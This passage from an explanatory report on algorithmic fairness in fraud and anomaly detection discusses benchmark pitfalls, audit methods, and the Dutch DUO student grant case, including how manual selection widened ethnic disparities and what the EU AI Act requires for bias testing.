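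A large difference in false alarm rates between groups can go unnoticed because of the share of true cases in the test set. For example, a detector might catch 60% of true cases in both groups but wrongly flag 3% of people who are not true cases in group A and 6% in group B.

| True cases in the test | Flag rate, A | Flag rate, B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 31.5% | 33.0% | 1.05 |
| 1% | 3.6% | 6.5% | 1.83 |

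When half the people in a test are true cases, correct flags far outnumber false alarms, and the detector seems to satisfy statistical parity. In a real population where 1% are true cases, the same detector would flag group B nearly twice as often as group A. Half the faces in Zhang and Davidson's test were anomalies, so the nearly equal numbers of flagged men and women are weaker evidence of equal treatment than they seem.

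Tuning can favour one detector over another. Shekhar and colleagues chose settings for FairOD by balancing parity against the ranking within each group, but they tuned the preprocessing methods for parity alone. This may partly explain why the preprocessing methods produced poorer rankings. Results also depend on the choice of detector. In *Tabular Data Adapters* (2025), the detector listed as best for a version of CelebA had an AUROC of 0.84, while the average over all detectors was 0.66. An agency without labels would not know which detector to pick. *We Need to Rethink Benchmarking in Anomaly Detection* (2025) argues that tests should cover preprocessing and the choice of settings as well as the algorithm, which seems right for fairness too.

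Finally, the result depends on the measure. On Wu and colleagues' CelebA data, FairOD had the smallest gap in true positive rates, 0.7 points, but it caught only 8.9% of anomalies. Picking 5,000 people at random would have caught about 10%. A fair test should therefore report accuracy as well as fairness. *Unsupervised Surrogate Anomaly Detection* uses a separate AUROC for each group, which can hide unequal false alarms at a shared threshold. Meissen and colleagues used subgroup-AUROC for this reason.

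Improving one measure of fairness often makes another worse. In experiments on four standard datasets, *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) found that existing fairness methods mostly moved unfairness from one measure to another, whereas better accuracy reduced the total. A method will therefore tend to look better than it is if researchers report only the measure it was designed to improve.

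### Groups that benchmarks leave out

The Bank Account Fraud datasets do not allow comparisons by race, sex or disability. CelebA has no race labels, and the COMPAS tests usually reduce race to two groups. Most datasets record sex as male or female, so they cannot show how a detector treats transgender people.

Datasets that record disability are rarer still, but *Accuracy Is Not Enough* uses one, which covers 166,875 submissions by 19,822 students at Britain's Open University. About 96% of the submissions passed, which left so few failures that the researchers raised the pass mark from 40 to 70 for their own test. An anomaly benchmark could keep the original mark and treat failures as the rare cases, although failing an assignment is another stand-in.

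*MacrOData* (2026), a general benchmark for anomaly detection, has 2,446 datasets, compared with 57 in ADBench, the previous standard collection. It gives every detector the same training and test cases and keeps some of the answers secret. This makes the comparison between detectors fair, but it doesn't show whether the detectors are fair to people. No benchmark devoted to fairness to people seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026. The closest is *Deep Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Brain Imaging*, which compares false alarms by sex and age, but only on brain scans.

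## Audits: finding bias in systems already in use

An audit examines a system already in use, so the auditor can study the people it is applied to and the threshold used to flag them, both of which benchmarks usually lack. But the auditor sees only what the organisation releases, and the organisation rarely knows whether the people it did not investigate should have been flagged.

### What each kind of access can establish

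An auditor who sees only a system's outputs can compare flag rates between groups if the auditor can determine each person's group. If the organisation also releases the results of its investigations, the auditor can compare precision. Neither comparison shows which feature caused a gap.

Seeing only some of a system's outputs can also exaggerate its bias. In 2023, Dutch journalists asked lawyers about clients whom DUO, the agency that pays student grants, had accused of misusing a grant. Of these 376 clients, 367 (97.6%) had a migration background, according to Algorithm Audit's *Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024). People who hire a lawyer are not a random sample of the accused. Official totals later showed that 79% to 85% of the students who formally objected, depending on the year, had a non-European background. The lawyers' figure correctly indicated a bias against students with a migration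 background, but it probably overstated their share of all accused students.

An auditor with access to the model and its training data can rescore people with one attribute changed, as Lighthouse Reports did in Rotterdam, and look for groups that are scarce in the training data. These checks show which inputs raise the score, but not whether the model makes more mistakes about one group than another.

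The third option is for the auditor to send the agency questions and receive totals. The agency, or a statistics office working for it, can link its records to protected attributes that the auditor may never see. For its audit of DUO, Algorithm Audit received totals from Statistics Netherlands on the origins of 1,401 groups of students. The totals covered every stage from the risk score to the final objection, so they were more useful for comparing errors than a copy of the model would have been.

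An auditor working from totals has to choose the groups in advance and trust that the agency ran the queries correctly, which Algorithm Audit says it could not guarantee. Statistics Netherlands also rounded counts to the nearest ten. In one small category, the published totals imply that 30 of 40 selected students had a non-European background, but the actual share could have been anywhere from 57% to 97%.

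### The cases that nobody looked for

Suppose an agency screens 10,000 members of a group, flags 500 and confirms that 200 of those are true cases. The other 300 are false alarms, so precision is 40%. Nobody has checked the 9,500 people it didn't flag. Suppose the agency is also confident that the group contains no more than 1,000 true cases, which puts the total between 200 and 1,000.

| True cases in the group | Normal members | False positive rate | True positive rate |
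|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 9,800 | 3.1% | 100% |
| 500 | 9,500 | 3.2% | 40% |
| 1,000 | 9,000 | 3.3% | 20% |

The unknown number of true cases among people the system did not flag barely affects the false positive rate but strongly affects the true positive rate, so an auditor cannot tell whether the system misses more true cases in one group than in another. That may be tolerable for welfare fraud, but a hospital with the same gap in its records would not know which groups' disease it was missing more often.

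Investigating a random sample of the people the system did not flag narrows the range. If the agency checks 500 of the 9,500 and finds ten true cases, it can estimate that the system missed 2% of them, or 190 people. The group then contains about 390 true cases, and the true positive rate is about 51%. With only ten true cases in the sample, the 95% range is still wide, from about 37% to 69%. The agency also has to investigate 490 people who did nothing wrong.

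A random sample removes bias in who gets investigated but not bias in how investigators judge what they find. Suppose investigators check 1,000 random people in each of two groups, and 40 people in each sample broke the rules. If the investigators judge everyone in group A correctly but wrongly find against 3% of the 960 innocent people in group B, they will record 40 violators in A and about 69 in B. The sample will then appear to show that members of B break the rules far more often.

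The same mistakes raise the system's recorded precision in B, because each wrongly confirmed flag counts as a correct one. A second investigator could judge some of the files without names or photographs, but this would be only a partial safeguard because the first investigator will already have decided what went into them.

### Checks on Dutch student grants

Dutch students who live away from their parents can get a larger grant. From 2012 to 2023, DUO, the Dutch student finance agency, gave each recipient a risk score between 0 and 180, based on type of education, age and distance from the parents' address. Vocational students, younger students and those registered near their parents scored higher. People wrote these rules by hand, but the methods for auditing them also apply to anomaly detectors and models trained on past cases.

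DUO's staff went through the students in order of score and chose whom to check. Inspectors then visited each chosen student's address to see whether the student lived there. They visited almost 27,000 students over the whole period and accused almost 10,000 of fraud, according to DutchNews.nl (2024).

When Algorithm Audit, a Dutch non-profit, first examined the system, it had no data on students' origins. It could use two random samples that DUO had investigated, one of 387 students in 2014 and one of 293 in 2017. DUO found misuse among 3.6% and 3.8% of these students, compared with 38.9% and 35.3% of the students it selected by risk in 2014 and 2019. Risk-based selection was much better than random selection at finding what inspectors recorded as misuse.

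But the samples did not support most of the scoring rules. Differences in misuse by age were not significant, and differences by type of education were significant in only one of the two years. Only distance was consistently linked to misuse, and only in some bands. DataGuidance reports that the Dutch data protection authority also found that the rules rested on "experience and common sense" without objective justification.

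Under European law, a neutral rule that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage is indirect discrimination unless it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. An unequal flag rate is therefore not unlawful by itself. A random sample can help show whether a rule is appropriate, because it tests whether the feature predicts the conduct among people the rule did not select.

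Data on students' origins became available in May 2024. Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) follows the students who held a grant in February 2014 through each stage. Students count as having a non-European background if they or a parent were born outside Europe. The last column compares students with a non-European background to students of Dutch origin.

| Stage | Students | Non-European background | Relative likelihood |
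|---|---|---|---|
| Received the grant | 248,650 | 22.0% | – |
| Scored as high risk | 42,800 | 36.0% | 2.0 |
| Selected by staff for a visit | 2,810 | 63.2% | 6.2 |
| Visited, no misuse found | 1,570 | 45.5% | 3.0 |
| Visited, misuse recorded | 1,240 | 86.3% | – |

About 1.3% of all recipients with a non-European background had a visit that found no misuse, compared with about 0.4% of those of Dutch origin. Because misuse is rare, these shares are close to the false positive rates. Education minister Robbert Dijkgraaf told parliament that the bias seemed "even more pronounced than we thought", according to Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024).

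A defender of the checks could point out that, in the same totals, inspectors recorded misuse in about 60% of visits to students with a non-European background and about 17% of visits to everyone else. If those findings were sound, staff had good reason to visit the first group more often, and should perhaps have visited others less.

The inspectors' visits may not have been sound. Erasmus Magazine's *Government apologises for discrimination by DUO in fraud detection* describes a study by the accountancy firm PwC, which reported that DUO had noticed "a certain bias" in the external inspectors' reports and apparently did nothing about it. Algorithm Audit could not examine the visits, so it left open whether the groups differed in actual misuse.

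The random samples were too small to decide the matter. If the 387 students sampled in 2014 had the same mix of backgrounds as all recipients, about 85 of them had a non-European background. At the average rate of misuse, only three of those 85 would be true cases.

The sample can be used to estimate how many cases DUO missed. If 3.6% of all recipients in 2014 misused the grant, there were about 9,000 cases. DUO found 1,240 of them, a true positive rate of roughly 14%. Allowing for sampling error, the rate was probably between 8% and 25%. Nobody knows whether students of Dutch origin who misused the grant were more likely than others to go undetected.

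### How reviewers widened the gap

At DUO, manual selection roughly tripled the gap left by the risk score, raising the relative likelihood for students with a non-European background from 2.0 to 6.2. Staff selected only about 6% of the students whom the rules had marked as high risk, so they had enough discretion to correct much of the bias in the score. This result matters for other audits because organisations often defend a score by pointing out that a person makes the final selection.

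The gap also appeared among students with similar scores. In the high-risk category, students with a non-European background were 5.5 times as likely to be selected as students of Dutch origin, and in the low-risk category they were 1.8 times as likely. In 2019, when most grant holders were vocational students, the figures were 3.6 and 4.2.

One likely cause is that DUO counted the same feature twice. Living close to their parents raised students' risk scores, and DUO then instructed staff to look for students who lived near their parents or with relatives. Students who shared a postcode with their parents had 3.7 times the average risk score but 8.3 times the average chance of a visit. For those up to a kilometre away, the figures were 3.0 and 6.8. Living close to one's parents is more common among students with a non-European background, so each use of the feature added to the gap.

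The instructions also excluded student houses from visits, which may have protected some groups more than others. Algorithm Audit found no sign that individual officials were prejudiced, but it did not investigate why their selections were so uneven. According to the PwC study, however, people within DUO already knew by 2010 that staff mainly selected vocational students "with a non-Dutch-sounding last name".

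Later review did not correct the disparity. DUO upheld objections at the same rate regardless of the student's origin, and Algorithm Audit concluded that the objection procedure was not biased. But if inspectors had wrongly accused one group more often and the procedure caught their mistakes, DUO should have upheld a larger share of that group's objections. The equal rates could mean that the accusations were equally sound, or that officials relied on the same inspection reports when they reconsidered them.

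*Bias in the Loop* (Ugale, 2026) argues that fraud examiners tend to rely too heavily on risk scores and look for familiar patterns. It recommends that agencies test how staff use a score as well as how accurate it is. The article contains no data, but the Dutch totals support this recommendation, because an audit of the scoring rules alone would have missed most of the disparity. Britain's benefits department hides the risk level from officials, which stops them from deferring to the score, but they can still be influenced by a surname.

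### Searching for bias without protected attributes

Many organisations cannot get totals from a statistics office. Algorithm Audit therefore developed a tool that searches for unequally treated groups without knowing anyone's ethnicity. Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm Using an Unsupervised Bias Detection Tool*, tested it on DUO's scores. The user first chooses what to compare, which in this case was whether the rules had marked a student as high risk. The tool then works as follows:

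1. Put everyone in a single cluster.
2. Find the cluster in which the chosen measure varies most, and split it in two according to the members' other features.
3. Repeat until further splits would make the clusters too small.
4. Test the differences between clusters on people whom the tool did not use to form them.

The last step is necessary because an algorithm that searches for the most unusual cluster will find one even in random data. Holstege and colleagues set aside 20% of the students for this test and corrected for the number of comparisons.

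They ran the tool on the 214,599 students from 2014 who had a usable score, and it produced three clusters. To check the result, they estimated the share of students with a non-European background from the official totals, which the tool had not used.

| Cluster | Students | Marked as high risk | Estimated non-European background |
|---|---|---|---|
| University students, mostly far from their parents | 56,354 | 3% | 10% |
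| Mostly students in higher professional education | 123,203 | 19% | 17% |
| More vocational students, living closer to their parents | 35,042 | 50% | 41% |

The cluster that fared worst under the rules contained the largest share of students with a non-European background. This is a useful warning sign, but the test was easy. The tool grouped students by education, age and distance, the three features in the scoring rules, so its clusters largely reproduced those rules. An auditor who already had the rules would have learned little from it. The tool would be more useful for a complex model whose workings the auditor can't see.

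The clusters also understate the disparity. An auditor who assumed that everyone in a cluster had the same chance of a high-risk score would estimate that the rules marked 28% of students with a non-European background and 18% of all others as high-risk, a ratio of about 1.5. The official totals give about 37% and 16%, a ratio of 2.3. Within each cluster, students with a non-European background must have been more likely to have the features that raised the score.

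Without the official totals, someone would have had to suspect that vocational education and living near one's parents were proxies for migration background. Holstege and colleagues accept that the tool cannot establish discrimination and see it as a starting point for experts. The tool is also unlikely to find a group whose members are spread across many clusters, so it is a poor way to look for bias against disabled people, whose circumstances vary widely.

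According to the OECD's *Unsupervised bias scan tool*, users can also search for clusters with high rates of false positives or false negatives. For a fraud system, missing outcomes are again a problem, because these error rates can be calculated only for people whose true outcomes are known. DUO had established the truth about only 3,179 students, all selected by its staff.

### Sensitive data and European law

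The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts the use of "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation but not age or sex. An organisation can therefore usually test for bias by age or sex without a special exception, but usually needs one to test for bias by ethnicity or most disabilities. The restriction is meant to protect people from discrimination, but it can also make discrimination harder to detect.

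The EU's AI Act of 2024 created an exception for companies that develop high-risk AI systems. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) amended the act, moving the exception to a new Article 4a and extending it to organisations that use high-risk systems and to the developers and users of other AI systems. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

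The exception applies only where using the data is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. For systems outside the high-risk category, and for organisations that merely use a high-risk one, the bias must also be likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights or to lead to unlawful discrimination. Article 4a then sets six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough.
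- Technical limits prevent re-use, and the organisation protects the data with up-to-date security and privacy measures such as pseudonyms.
- Only authorised people have access, under documented controls.
- No other party receives the data or gains access to it.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias, or at the end of the retention period if that comes first.
- Its records explain why it needed the data.

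Some of these conditions could make audits harder. The ban on access by other parties seems to leave an outside auditor dependent on queries that the organisation runs, much as Algorithm Audit was. Deleting the data after a correction protects the people concerned, but the organisation may need the same data a year later to check whether the bias has returned. An organisation may also struggle to argue that it needs individual records where a statistics office can supply anonymous totals.

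The wider exception permits testing but does not require it. Only the developers of high-risk systems must look for bias, and Annex III of the AI Act lists most of the relevant uses. The list includes systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits, or to reduce, revoke or reclaim them. It also includes software that monitors exams for prohibited behaviour, some police profiling in criminal investigations, and assessments of the security risk that a traveller poses at the border.

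The list mostly leaves out two large areas of fraud detection. Annex III covers credit scoring but exempts systems that detect financial fraud, so a bank's fraud detector is generally not high-risk. The act's preamble also says that systems for the administrative work of tax and customs authorities should not count as law enforcement. DUO's scoring rules might not be covered by the act at all, because the preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people. The exception for bias testing would then not cover them either.

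As of December 2026, the duties for high-risk systems do not yet apply, because the amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III. A system already in use by then is exempt unless its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. A welfare agency could therefore run an existing model for more than three years before the act requires anyone to examine its data for bias. Discrimination law and the GDPR still apply in the meantime.

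### What agencies did afterwards

The minister stopped DUO's risk-based checks before any audit of them had appeared, immediately after news organisations reported in June 2023 that students with a migration background were facing more checks. DUO has since checked only a random sample, according to *Kabinetsreactie onderzoek naar controleproces uitwonendenbeurs*, the response of the education ministry (Ministerie van OCW) to the PwC study. An official apology came in March 2024, after the first audits.

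The audits probably had more influence on the compensation that followed. The government set aside €61 million to repay fines and reclaimed grants to more than 10,000 students. LINDA.'s *Studenten krijgen onterechte boetes voor studiebeursfraude terug* reports that it did not try to separate the innocent from the guilty, because the ministry regarded the evidence as unlawful in every case. By April 2026 the government also planned to pay €2,000 in damages to each student who had been fined. The MP Diederik Boomsma objected in *Motie van het lid Boomsma* (2026), though he agreed that people wrongly labelled as fraudsters deserve compensation. A reliable record of who had misused the grant would have made that dispute much easier to settle.

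Audits elsewhere have also varied in whether they led to change. Amsterdam, Britain's benefits department and the American tax agency all changed course after a test or study of their systems. Rotterdam, however, had suspended its model two years before Lighthouse Reports published its findings, and Denmark's benefits authority rejected Amnesty International's criticism.

A Dutch state commission on discrimination and racism now recommends that the government stop using data-driven profiling in public services altogether, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Stop DUO-style fraud detection, advises state commission*. At DUO, removing the score but still letting staff select whom to check would have kept the step that widened the gap most. Random checks avoid both the score and staff selection, but at the rates found in 2014 they uncover about a tenth as much misuse per check. If DUO keeps the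 results and has them linked to students' origins, random checks will also gradually build up the sample that its auditors lacked. By April 2026, DUO was working with the ministry on a new process for the checks, according to the Ministerie van OCW (2026).
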